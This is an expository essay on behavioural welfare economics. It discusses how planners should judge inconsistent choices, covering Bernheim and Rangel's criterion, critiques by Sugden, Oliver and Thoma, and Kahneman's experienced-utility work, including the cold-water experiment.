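Because this view never overrules a person's choices, it leaves some comparisons unsettled. Suppose a woman would pay at most $3 for a mug but, once she owns it, would not sell it for less than $6. If buying and selling are treated as two frames, she prefers the mug to $2 in both and prefers $7 to the mug in both. Between $3 and $6, she keeps her money as a buyer and keeps the mug as a seller, so under this view her choices don't show which is better for her. A planner can conclude that she gains if the mug costs her $2 and loses if it costs her $7, but not whether she gains or loses at $4.50.

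Two options can be unranked without being equally good. The mug is unranked against both $4 and $5, but she would always take $5 over $4. If unranked options were equally good, $4 and $5 would each be as good as the mug, and therefore as good as each other.

Bernheim treats such a range as an ordinary result of applied work. The mug is worth between $3 and $6 to her, just as a pair of football tickets might be worth between $50 and $60 to someone else. The range narrows as the person's choices become more consistent, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that their measure approaches the standard one as the inconsistencies shrink. Economists had long assumed that small anomalies in behaviour could do little harm to welfare analysis, but they could not check this without a measure that covers inconsistent people.

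### Unanimity and Arrow's theorem

P* resembles a unanimity rule across contexts. The P-bet counts as better than the $-bet only if the person doesn't favour the $-bet in any context. Bernheim and Rangel show that P* matches unanimity exactly if the person has a consistent ranking within each context and any set of options could come up in any context. P* also works when these conditions fail. Ruth's picks went round in a circle within a single context, so she had no consistent ranking there, but P* still produced two comparisons.

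If unanimity settles too little, the obvious remedy is a less demanding way of combining the contexts. A theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 limits what such a remedy can achieve. Arrow was concerned with combining the rankings of different people, but the result applies equally to the rankings that one person reveals in different contexts. Suppose there are at least three options, and the planner wants a rule with these properties:

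- It produces a complete and transitive ranking from any combination of rankings, one for each context.
- It ranks x above y if every context does.
- Its ranking of two options depends only on how the contexts rank those two.
- No single context always decides the result.

Arrow proved that no rule has all of these properties. Majority voting shows how things go wrong. Suppose Ruth's choices differ across three contexts, and that this time they form a consistent ranking within each:

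| Context | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | P-bet | $-bet | cash |
| Pricing | $-bet | cash | P-bet |
| Choosing a day ahead | cash | P-bet | $-bet |

The P-bet ranks above the $-bet in two of the three contexts, the $-bet ranks above the cash in two, and the cash ranks above the P-bet in two, so majority rule produces a cycle. The planner could instead give each option points for its place in each context. This always produces a ranking, but whether the P-bet finishes above the $-bet can then depend on where the cash is placed.

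P* avoids the problem because it doesn't have to be complete. A planner who tries to recover a true preference usually lets the ranking from one context override the others, such as the ranking shown by a person's choices when fully informed. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem, but the planner needs a reason to favour that context, and the rankings don't provide one.

The theorem has less force than it may seem to, because it concerns rules that must work for every possible pattern of choice. A person often ranks options in much the same way across contexts, and then a majority rule may never produce a circle. Arrow's rules also take no account of how strongly the person favours an option in each context. With the mug, that strength can be measured in money, and a planner could value the mug at $4.50, halfway between the woman's buying and selling prices. But her choices don't show that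 buying and selling deserve equal weight.

Counting contexts also raises a problem that elections don't have, because an analyst can create as many variations of a frame as they like, as Bernheim noted in his lecture. If an experimenter asks for prices on ten slightly different forms, pricing counts ten times and picking only once. Counting how often people meet each context in ordinary life would give a different answer, but there's no obvious reason to trust the common contexts more, since people may understand their options best in a rare one.

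Bernheim and Rangel argue that the planner can't resolve the conflict just by asking Ruth which of her choices should count, because her answer would be one more choice, made in one more context. Adding it to the others can create new conflicts but cannot remove old ones. It would settle the matter only if the planner gave it authority over the rest, and the planner would have to justify that too. Asking her to choose again at a higher level raises the same problem, and her answers at different levels might conflict.

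### Discarding choices made on a misunderstanding

The planner can still make P* rank more pairs of options by using fewer choices, because there are then fewer choices to contradict each ranking. In principle the planner could discard choices until none conflicted, so Bernheim needs a reason for discarding some that does not depend on already knowing what the person prefers.

Bernheim answers by separating two parts of a decision. The person works out what the options are and what they lead to, then chooses among them. Bernheim doubts that anyone can explain the choosing well enough to identify a true preference, but he thinks evidence can show when someone has misunderstood the options. He calls a choice a characterization failure if it rests on a view of the options or their results that conflicts with information the person had.

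In Bernheim's main example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both but misremembers, and takes the yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. This is a characterization failure, but she may like pears better than apples anyway, so Bernheim calls her choice a mistake only if she would take the red box after looking again. This definition doesn't rely on a true preference, so it avoids the circularity described earlier. The planner doesn't have to know that Norma expected bananas, only that she had forgotten the pears and that a reminder changes her choice.

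The planner could detect such a failure by asking Norma what is in the boxes before she chooses, or by tracking a voter's eyes to see which items on a list they never look at. What people say afterwards can also help, but only if it shows what they understood when they chose. "I forgot there were pears in this box" suggests a misunderstanding, while "I wish I had picked the red box" may express only a change of mind.

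Bernheim applies this demanding standard even to work he otherwise respects. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers buy less when the shelf price includes sales tax than when the shop adds the tax at the till. They inferred that shoppers make mistakes when the label leaves out the tax. Bernheim objects that most shoppers knew the tax rates when asked, so ignorance can't be the explanation. They might not have thought of the tax as they shopped, but they might also mind the payment more when a label reminds them that part of it goes to the government. In the second case, neither choice involves a misunderstanding, and the planner should keep both.

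### One asset described in two ways

Bernheim, Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi applied these ideas in an experiment on whether financial education helps people make better decisions. Allcott and Taubinsky had treated informed buyers' choices as free of error in their study of light bulbs. Treating the choices of people who had taken a course the same way would assume the answer, because the course might change behaviour through pressure or deference to the teacher rather than through understanding.

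Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi instead had people value the same asset under two descriptions. In Bernheim's illustration, the opaque version is a $10 investment that earns 6% a day, compounded daily for 15 days. The plain version pays $24 in 15 days. They are the same asset, give or take a few cents:

- With compound interest: $10 × 1.06¹⁵ = $23.97
- With simple interest, the likely error: $10 + 15 × $0.60 = $19

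Suppose Norman would pay up to $16 for the plain version but only $12 for the opaque one. The difference shows that the description affects him, but it does not show which valuation to discard. At this stage, P* gives only a range from $12 to $16. The researcher then tests whether he understands compound interest. If he fails, there is evidence that he misunderstood the opaque version and none that he misunderstood the plain one, so the planner discards the $12 and keeps the $16.

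The harm now depends on the gap between the valuations. If the opaque version costs $13, Norman turns down something worth $16 to him and loses $3. If it costs $11, he buys it under either description and loses nothing. If the price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $24, his expected loss is (16 − 12)² / (2 × 24), or about 33 cents. Because the gap is squared, halving it would cut the expected loss to a quarter.

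The course did not improve welfare overall by this measure, although it looked like a success by the usual standards. People learned much about compound interest and said they used it, and their valuations of the opaque assets rose, which should offset the common tendency to underestimate compounding. But the knowledge came from the substantive parts of the course, while only the motivational parts changed behaviour, so valuations rose largely regardless of whether a person's had been too low. Suppose one student undervalues the opaque asset by $4 and another values it correctly. If a motivational lesson raises both valuations by $4, the first student's error disappears, but the second now overvalues the asset by $4.

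The result supports the method, because a study that measured only knowledge or the average change in behaviour would have approved the course. It does assume that people care only about how much money they receive and when. The method also needs a plain description of the same option. Ruth already has one, because she knows the odds and prizes of both bets, so the planner has no grounds to discard either her pick or her prices.

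### How much remains unranked, and who decides

Critics complain that P* settles the fewest comparisons when choices vary most, which is when planners most want help. One stray choice can also remove a comparison that a thousand others support. Bernheim accepts that P* will sometimes leave too much unsettled. He calls it "intellectually honest" to admit the ambiguity, and says that a planner who wants a more definite answer should look for better evidence about which choices rest on a misunderstanding.

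He also argues that conflicting choices can leave less in doubt than one would expect. With Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov, he studied default contributions to American workplace pensions. Employees behave as if changing the default were extremely burdensome. One theory treats that burden as real, while others attribute most of it to inattention or procrastination. Counting the burden in full or heavily discounting it made surprisingly little difference to the results about the best default, because only employees who opt out bear it, and on average it appears to be low for them.

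This is a good reply for pensions, but it depends on a fortunate fact about who opts out. Without such a fact, the planner may still have to act. An employer must set some default even if P* ranks no default above another, and acknowledging the ambiguity does not help the employer choose one.

Another objection is that P* was meant to keep out the planner's own judgement, but the planner still has to use judgement to decide which choices to discard. Addiction is a hard case. Bernheim and Rangel cite evidence that addictive drugs disrupt a brain system that learns which cues predict a reward, and they conclude that the planner should discard choices an addict makes in the presence of those cues. But a critic could say that the addict knows what the drug will do and, at that moment, wants it very much. Whether a craving is a false forecast or a strong desire is partly a question of interpretation.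 Sugden would not let the planner discard such choices.

Bernheim does not claim to remove all judgement. He asks analysts to state their reasons for discarding a choice so that others can challenge them, and to repeat the analysis under different views about which choices count. He also does not let them discard choices merely because a theory implies that people are biased. If Norman never orders salad, and no one can find a setting in which he would, Bernheim will not accept that Norman really prefers salad and that habit stops him from ordering it. Goldin and Reck's method counts the shortsighted worker as preferring to stay out of the pension plan. So by Bernheim's standard, too, that worker is better off outside the plan, provided the worker understands the consequences.

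### When choosing itself affects how people fare

P* also requires the planner to separate the options from the circumstances of choosing. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if the planner chose on the person's behalf. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the option. But a car is no longer "the car I chose for myself" if the planner chooses it, so the planner has to leave that feature out of the description of the option to learn anything from the person's own choices. This amounts to assuming that people care about the act of choosing only for what they get by it.

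People sometimes care whether they chose an outcome themselves or someone else imposed it. In his 2008 lecture, Bernheim described a man who must either split a sum of money equally with a partner or keep it all. He splits it because he would feel guilty otherwise, yet he might be happiest if someone else gave him all the money and left him blameless. Offering him the option of having someone else impose the unequal split doesn't help, because he would be responsible for taking that option and might feel just as guilty. He could choose the equal split every time, and P* would rank it higher, even though a planner who gave him the whole sum would make him better off.

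Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, take up this problem for guilt, pride and anxiety. They redefine what a person gets as the sensations it produces, and combine evidence from choices with people's reports of how they feel. In principle, this lets a planner value an outcome that someone else imposes, because it can produce different sensations when it is imposed than when the person chooses it. The approach gives reports of well-being a larger role than they had in Bernheim's 2016 article, which allowed them mainly as a way to predict choices.

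Bernheim and colleagues tested the approach in a laboratory experiment on redistributing money and in surveys about economic decisions with real consequences. In the 2024 version they concluded that the standard methods mismeasure welfare in such situations because what people prefer depends on the set they are choosing from. Letting people choose among sets of options did not solve the problem. Asking them how happy or satisfied they were did not solve it either, because their answers missed some of what mattered to their welfare.

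## The view that neither choice is the wrong one

Bernheim's planner gives no verdict on Ruth's two bets, because neither her pick nor her prices rest on a misunderstanding. Perhaps one bet is better for Ruth by her own standards, and the planner cannot find out which. Or perhaps nothing about Ruth settles which bet is better for her. Writers who oppose correcting people's choices often argue that the planner doesn't know which option is better, and then conclude that there was no fact to know.

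If there is a fact about what Ruth prefers and the planner doesn't know it, the planner should look for better evidence, and Ruth may be losing something in the meantime. If there is no such fact, studying her further is a waste of time, and a planner who overrides one of her responses isn't correcting a mistake.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) insist on this distinction in *'On the Econ within'*, a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who found their criticism of true preferences unconvincing except where it repeated familiar worries, such as how hard these preferences are to discover. They answer that there is no general reason to expect people to have preferences of the required kind at all. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman have given arguments for both claims. In *The precision fallacy*, the philosopher Thoma (2026) cites them for the complaint that planners lack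 adequate methods for identifying true preferences. Oliver cites their book *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) for the idea that two inconsistent choices may both reflect what a person values.

### Oliver's "error error"

Oliver first argues that a planner can't know all the desires behind another person's choices, and that asking for a considered opinion doesn't reliably reveal them. Smokers who say on reflection that they want to quit may be giving the answer they think the interviewer wants, or may be overlooking what they get out of smoking. A pensioner who wishes she had saved more may no longer remember what she wanted the money for at thirty. So far, the argument shows only that the planner doesn't know what these people want.

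He next argues that the setting of a choice can change what an outcome is worth to the person. Cafeteria customers may take whichever of fruit and cake is at the front because food there seems fresher, or because they notice how well it would go with the rest of their lunch. If so, a customer who takes the cake on Monday and the fruit on Tuesday may have made two good choices. Inconsistency then does not prove error, and economists who treat it as proof are making a mistake that Oliver calls the "error error".

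His most persuasive example is a puzzle that Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the version below, a person will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. They choose between A and B, and then, in a separate problem, between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
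| D | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people choose A and then D, which expected utility theory does not allow. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so those tickets give no reason to prefer either option in a pair. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. Oliver asks what is wrong with giving certainty extra weight when it is available. Choosing A spares a person the worry of drawing ticket 1 and the misery of having thrown away a fortune. Choosing C doesn't provide that security, since both C and D will probably pay nothing.

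This is a good defence of choosing A and D because Oliver can say what the person gets from A besides the money. It is harder to say what Ruth gets from pricing the $-bet that she wouldn't get from picking it, since the odds and the prizes are the same either way. Oliver relies on a different argument for her case.

### Whether a consistent direction shows intent

In preference reversals, people choose the P-bet but put the higher price on the $-bet much more often than they do the opposite. Oliver reasons that if people simply had trouble understanding the bets, the inconsistencies would be random, and so about equally common in both directions. He concludes that the systematic direction "implies intentionality", and adds that most people stood by their answers when an interviewer explained the inconsistency.

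But errors can run in one direction without anyone intending them to, as when a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy. If a question about money fixes people's attention on the $16 prize, most of them may price the $-bet too high, and the reversals will run one way. Oliver himself thinks the most likely explanation is that people anchor on the prizes when they price bets, and he sees no obvious error in doing so. He may be right, but a price raised by an anchor is hardly a sign of intention.

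Even purely random mistakes need not balance out. Suppose everyone in a group truly prefers the P-bet. Picking is easy, so only 10% of them take the wrong bet by accident. Pricing is harder, and 40% put the two prices in the wrong order. If the two kinds of slip are unrelated, then:

- 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% pick the P-bet and price the $-bet higher.
- 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% pick the $-bet and price the P-bet higher.

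Reversals in the usual direction are six times as common as those in the opposite direction, even though every reversal is an accident. Ruth may still have meant both of her responses, but the direction of the reversals is poor evidence that she did.

Oliver anticipates part of this objection in a footnote. He admits that people may understand picking better than pricing and may overprice the $-bet for that reason, in which case a clearer presentation could remove most of the reversals. Even then, he says, the planner might only have concealed a valid inconsistency. This reply means that no experiment on presentation could count against his view, because he can treat any reversals that survive a clearer presentation as intended and say that the new presentation hid the rest.

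### Whether anyone could refute the claim that context matters

Oliver says that the position of a dish may affect its value to customers in ways that a third party can't discern. Nobody could disprove this general claim, because every possible choice is compatible with it. But more specific versions can be disproved. If customers take the cake at the front because it looks fresher, a sign saying that the kitchen made everything at eight o'clock should weaken the effect of position. If it doesn't, freshness was probably not the reason.

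An experiment with snacks comes close to a test of this kind. As Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden recount in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Some workers chose after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungrier, and the experimenters varied the delivery time separately. For any given delivery time, workers who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to ask for something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar. Hunger can make a Mars bar more enjoyable, but the workers would get the snack a week later, and how hungry they would be then didn't depend on when they chose. So hunger, the most natural explanation of how context might change the snack's value, doesn't explain the difference in their choices.

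The hungry workers didn't necessarily choose wrongly, since people who have just had lunch may underestimate how much they will want chocolate next week. Similarly, in one experiment, students who already owned a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden think it would be very difficult to argue that ownership is a good reason for doubling the value of a mug, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Their defence of inconsistent choices differs from Oliver's because they are prepared to grant that the context is irrelevant to what is good for the person, and they still deny that either choice has to be a mistake.

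### The cafeteria and the inner rational agent

They mainly criticise an argument that Thaler and Sunstein make using the example of a cafeteria. The director knows that customers tend to take whatever she displays most prominently. She has to put something at the front, so she can't avoid influencing them. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should choose the arrangement that makes customers best off, judged by what they would choose if they made no errors.

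Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden imagine a customer called Joe, who takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. They ask whether SuperReasoner would choose the same dish wherever it was placed.

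SuperReasoner would choose the same dish whatever the display if reasoning could always determine how much pleasure is worth a given loss of health, but nobody has given a good reason to think it can. Suppose his reasons favour neither dish. He still feels the same pull as Joe towards the one at the front, and he breaks no rule of good reasoning by following it. So even a perfect reasoner's choices could vary with the display, and the director who asks what Joe would choose without his failings may find that there is no single answer.

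If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap arbitrarily, but the real Joe did not have this imaginary person's arbitrary ranking all along. Assuming that he did is what Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call the model of the "inner rational agent", in which a perfectly consistent chooser is trapped inside a psychological shell. They object that planners proceed as if everyone could judge without error and reach the same ranking in every context, though they don't accuse economists of literally believing in such an agent.

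Leonard Savage, a founder of expected utility theory, first gave the usual answers to Allais's puzzle, A and D. He then laid the gambles out by ticket, as in the table above, and asked whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for 10 chances in 11 of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he kept A, switched from D to C and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden point out that he had added a third choice to the two that conflicted and decided to trust it. He was entitled to do that, but someone who felt surer about D could have switched from A to B and been just as consistent.

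They also argue that psychologists don't need the idea of error to explain such choices. To explain what Joe does, a psychologist has to say how the display directs his attention and how attention changes the weight he gives to health and pleasure. Calling one way of attending "correct" adds nothing to the explanation. That is true, but it doesn't show that there is no correct answer. A psychologist could explain why a child writes that 7 × 8 is 54 without mentioning that it is 56, and the child would still be wrong. Their case therefore depends on the argument about SuperReasoner, which gives a reason to doubt that a choice between cake and fruit always has a right answer in the way a sum does.

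Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden accept an independent standard where one exists. Some energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to find the cheapest. It is reasonable to call this a mistake, because customers want to pay less for what they use and anyone can rank the bills.

### Preferences that people make up on the spot

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, whose experiments made preference reversals well known, are also associated with the idea that people construct many of their preferences when asked for them. Bernheim finds this account the most plausible. When Ruth prices a bet, she may start from its prize, and when she picks between two bets, she may compare them feature by feature and become more cautious.

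An answer constructed on the spot can still be wrong, as it can in long division. Whether one of Ruth's answers is wrong depends on whether her underlying desires and attitudes, together with the rules of good reasoning, would support only one answer. Thoma explains why they might not, using the example of a person choosing between two flats at the same rent. One is small and tasteful, with a short commute. The other is large, tacky and close to nature, with a long commute. The person prefers the small flat after an annoying journey, but prefers the large one when in an estate agent's office full of pictures of beautiful landscapes. The person cares about all of these things, but there may be nothing in her mind that determines how much extra space makes up for a longer journey.

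Thoma is willing to assume that this person ought to have a single, stable ranking, because otherwise an estate agent who charged a fee for each change of mind could take her money indefinitely. But it would be a mistake to infer from this that one of the possible rankings is already hers. Thoma calls this mistake the precision fallacy. Ruth's planner would commit it by treating the money pump as evidence that Ruth preferred one of the bets all along.

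Thoma doesn't think every inconsistency arises this way. In a shorter piece, she describes how her choice of milk at work varies with the coffee machine's default setting. She argues that defenders of true preferences face a dilemma in explaining such choices. If her true preference is her actual judgement about which milk is best, she acts against her better judgement whenever she takes the other milk. That does happen, but it is an unrealistic account of most such choices. If her true preference is instead the one she would have if she were ideally rational, it may not be connected closely enough to what she actually wants.

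### Replies in defence of true preferences

Hausman thinks a planner can sometimes identify what Joe prefers without imagining a perfect reasoner inside him. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then health and appearance matter more to him than sweets, and he truly prefers the fruit.

Infante and colleagues reply by imagining more of Joe's day. Looking in the mirror when he isn't hungry, he regrets eating the cake. But if he had brought too little money for cake, he might have stood in the cafeteria regretting that he had to eat the fruit. Joe can't settle the matter by saying which mood reflects his true self, any more than Ruth could by saying which of her choices should count. This reply is strong if Joe really would regret either choice. But the story doesn't fit a man who wishes he weren't eating the cake even while he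 eats it, and his regret gives the planner much better evidence of what he prefers.

DesRoches, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, looks for a standard firmer than regret. He supposes that Joe has a commitment to his health that he cares about, endorses on reflection, and keeps from one setting to the next. Joe has also adopted an eating plan that fits this commitment. If he then takes cake that the plan excludes, his choice is a mistake by a standard he still holds in the cafeteria. This answers the story about the mirror, provided that Joe's commitment is stable. But a commitment to health rarely settles what to eat at a particular lunch, because a healthy diet has room for some cake. DesRoches accepts that his account does not apply to every choice, and Ruth probably has no comparable commitment about bets.

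A defender of true preferences can also concede that some of them depend on context, and say that whether a planner may correct a choice depends on why the context affects it. A diner who enjoys the same dish more in a handsome restaurant cares about the surroundings, so her choice needs no correction. If she orders the dish because she has confused it with another, the planner has a mistake to correct. If she wavers because she has never settled how much she values taste against health, a planner who corrects her is settling the question for her. This approach seems more sensible than a general rule for or against correction, but it requires the planner to tell an unsettled trade-off from a settled one that the person applies badly, and both could produce exactly the same orders.

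### Opportunity instead of welfare

Sugden draws a more radical conclusion from the cafeteria example. He thinks economists should stop trying to rank options by how well they serve people's interests and instead ask what people have the opportunity to get. He considers the benevolent director a fiction and thinks economists should address their advice to citizens. Joe may know that his choices vary with the display and still want public officials to respect them. Sugden argues that Joe benefits from being able to get what he wants "when he wants it and is willing to pay for it".

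We can apply this opportunity criterion without a theory of what Joe prefers. If the counter has only fruit and the owner adds cake at a price Joe could pay, Joe gains an opportunity, whichever he chooses. Sugden also reminds the planner that the owner has interests. If the owner puts cakes at the front because they may spoil sooner than fruit, Sugden sees nothing wrong with that.

But swapping the cake and the fruit neither adds nor removes an option, so the director can't use the criterion to decide how to arrange the counter. A commercial owner can go by profit, but an employer choosing the default for a pension plan, with every option open under either default, needs some other basis.

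Bernheim agrees with Sugden that the inner rational agent is a myth, but objects that the opportunity criterion leaves too little room for asking whether people understand what they are choosing. Oliver finds this convincing and makes an exception for plain misunderstanding. He imagines a British shop owner who orders shoes from overseas without realising that the manufacturer uses American sizes. A planner who points out the difference doesn't need to know anything else about what the owner wants.

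### Manipulation and the missing standard

Oliver's other exception is for manipulation. Suppose a shopkeeper notices that her discounted biscuits sell better beside the same biscuits at full price, and she arranges the shelf that way. Oliver doesn't regard a choice swayed by such a comparison as an obvious error. But he says that because the shopkeeper deliberately uses the effect for her own benefit, the resulting purchases conflict with customers' "unmanipulated preferences", and the government may be justified in stepping in.

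A second shop might have an identical shelf only because a careless assistant put the full-price biscuits next to the others. The customers there see the same display, feel the same temptation and pay the same price. If nothing shows that they chose wrongly, the first shopkeeper's motive can't give her customers a preference that their choices violate. But if customers have unmanipulated preferences, those in the second shop have them too, and a planner could use those preferences to correct their choices as well. Oliver's exception seems to rely on the kind of standard that he denies planners can have.

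Oliver might define the standard by what customers would buy without the full-price biscuits on the shelf. A shop could easily measure that, but it would be a choice in one more context, and he gives no reason why that context should take priority over the other. Every shelf has some arrangement, and any arrangement may sway some customers. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's criterion of consumer autonomy doesn't distinguish the two shops either, since customers in both may be unaware of what swayed them.

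The exception makes more sense as a rule about how sellers may behave. Sugden would forbid sellers to deceive customers or obstruct their dealings with competitors, and an inspector could detect either practice without knowing what any customer prefers. He would allow psychological cues. Oliver would restrict some of these too, and would have the public decide in open debate which ones are unacceptable. People can reasonably vote to ban a sales trick because they think it unfair, but their vote wouldn't show that anyone who bought the biscuits would have been better off without them.

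### What a planner should do

Sugden's planner would let Ruth play the bet she picks and trade at the prices she names, and would police fraud. Oliver wants governments to do more. He gives priority to education, health care and a basic level of income, because people need these to make decisions that are really their own. He also supports "boosts", which are short pieces of training or clearer ways of presenting information. For example, a doctor might say that 1 in 100 people are at risk instead of giving the risk as 0.01, and someone who learns how displays affect people might decide to keep the chocolate at the back of the cupboard. Oliver expects boosts to have only a marginal effect, since people need time and willingness to learn, and he worries that they could remove legitimate inconsistencies.

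Unlike Sugden, Thoma doesn't give up on welfare. She may switch between skimmed and full-fat milk but always take either over cream, and that is enough for whoever stocks the office fridge to leave out the cream. She thinks Bernheim and Rangel's framework handles such cases correctly. A planner who wants a more precise ranking can bring in another value, such as health. But Thoma says the planner should then admit that they are no longer measuring only what people want, and that the choice of value should be under democratic control.

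Sometimes the planner can't leave the decision to the person. A doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers conflict. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would let the doctor turn those answers into a consistent ranking, much as an economist mapping unemployment may have to assign a single address to someone with two homes. They call this "regularisation", and object only if the doctor claims to have discovered what the patient really preferred. A planner who had to choose a bet for Ruth when she couldn't be reached would be in the same position.

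## The view that experience or the long-run self decides

A planner who has to choose for Ruth could also use a standard beyond her two responses, such as which bet would feel better to her, or what she would want if she knew everything relevant or were less close to the decision. Unlike under Bernheim's test for misunderstanding, a choice can be a mistake under these standards even when the person fully understands the options. The planner then has to explain why the standard should override the person's choice.

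### Adding up how things feel

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so his choices show no preference between the toasters, but he is better off with the one that doesn't shock him. They conclude that the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, which they call decision utility, can differ from how good or bad it feels, which they call experienced utility.

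They start from instant utility, a measure of how pleasant or unpleasant a single moment is, which people can report as it happens. They then set out three conditions for the total utility of an episode:

- Adding a stretch that feels neutral does not change the total.
- Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

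These conditions hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by ∫ v(u(t)) dt, where u(t) is instant utility at time t and v is a function that never decreases and gives 0 for a neutral moment. The function v turns ratings that only rank moments into amounts an observer can add. If differences between ratings are already meaningful, the observer can add up the ratings themselves. Ten minutes at +3 and five minutes at −2 then come to 30 − 10 = 20, in either order.

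The argument depends mostly on the third condition, which assumes that each rating already includes any effect of what came before. A strenuous walk feels different after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk, and the ratings during the walk have to capture that difference.

### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people choose the experience with less total pain. In the short trial, 32 male students put one hand in moderately painful 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed it to about 15°C. Half the students had the short trial first. During both trials, they rated their discomfort from 0 to 14 by adjusting a row of lights. They expected a third trial,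 and the experimenters let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

After 60 seconds, average discomfort was almost the same in the short trial (8.44) and the long one (8.34). The extra half-minute hurt less but was still unpleasant. A student who wanted to minimise pain would therefore repeat the short trial, yet 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the long one. In a second experiment, without the continuous reports of discomfort, 24 of 37 chose the long trial.

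The experimenters think the students compared memories. In related studies, people's overall judgement of an unpleasant episode was close to an average of its worst moment and its last, and its length hardly mattered. Among the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell during the extra half-minute, it went from about 8.5 to 4.4. If 8.5 was also the worst moment, the averages are:

- Short trial: (8.5 + 8.5) / 2 = 8.5
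- Long trial: (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45

Of these students, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief as the water warmed, so their two averages were about equal. Only 5 of them chose the long trial. This pattern is good evidence for the explanation, though the groups are small.

### A mistake or a preference about memories

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues call the choice a mistake. None of the students mentioned an advantage of the long trial that made the extra pain worthwhile. The experimenters also doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have chosen to keep a hand in slowly warming water instead. Most students rated the long trial as causing less discomfort overall, although it contained all the pain of the short trial and more. One muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe unpublished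 experiments in which people who compared hypothetical records of two such trials almost always chose the shorter one.

But the pain ends within 90 seconds and the memory lasts longer, so a person could reasonably accept some pain for a better memory. Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman studied 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. For a random half, the doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after finishing, which was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before. Those patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the others did. The experimenters hoped this would make people more willing to come back for another examination. If it led to someone's cancer being found early, the extra minute would be worth it on almost any view.

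A better memory can also make a person feel better later, and the sum of feelings can include those later feelings. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin treat the slide shows and stories after a safari as part of its outcome. In the cold-water experiment, if discomfort fell steadily from 8.5 to 4.4 over the extra half-minute, it averaged 6.45 and added about 194 point-seconds of discomfort (30 × 6.45). A memory that spared the student one point of discomfort for a little over three minutes would offset this. There is no sign that the students got such a benefit, and the relief straight afterwards was stronger after the short trial.

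A person might instead care about having a past they are glad to look back on, regardless of how looking back feels. Adding up feelings would then be the wrong standard. Few people treasure the memory of a hand in cold water, so the experimenters are probably right that these students were not suffering for the sake of the memory. Someone who would gladly repeat a miserable climb is much less clearly making a mistake.

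Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues themselves saw a difficulty for doctors. If asked in advance, few patients would agree to some additional, milder pain solely to improve their memory of a procedure. But patients who had been through the procedure both with and without the added pain would generally choose to repeat the longer version. The experimenters say there may be no straightforward answer to which preference has authority.

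### Where feelings leave something out

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin apply their method only where a "separate value judgment" makes experienced utility the relevant standard. That judgement is easy to make about cold water, because pain is nearly all that is at stake, but harder to make about Ruth's bets. A planner could have her play each bet many times and record how she felt, but if she wanted the $16 to give to her son, the record would leave out much of what she cared about.

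Bernheim makes a similar point with an imaginary pill that produces all the sensations of a two-week holiday and leaves the person convinced that it happened. He suspects many people would still choose the real holiday. A planner who counted only feelings would have to treat the two as equally good and so have no grounds for respecting that choice.

He also doubts that reports of happiness measure how people feel. Suppose a woman rates her happiness from 1 to 7 and uses 4 for whatever is normal in her life. A better job raises her rating to 6, but the rating drifts back to 4 as good days become normal. She may still be as happy as when she answered 6, but now rate that level of happiness as 4.

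Kahneman and Sugden (2005) explored a proposal to base economic appraisal on experienced utility instead of preferences. They argued that people predict their own feelings badly, partly because they underestimate how far they will get used to new circumstances. Measuring feelings directly might avoid the inconsistencies these errors cause. Bernheim objects that people could give the same reports even if they predicted their feelings correctly and did not get used to anything, because the way they use the rating scale could shift. This objection has little force against the cold-water experiment, where each student used the same scale twice within minutes. It is more serious for a planner comparing a person's life before and after a new job.

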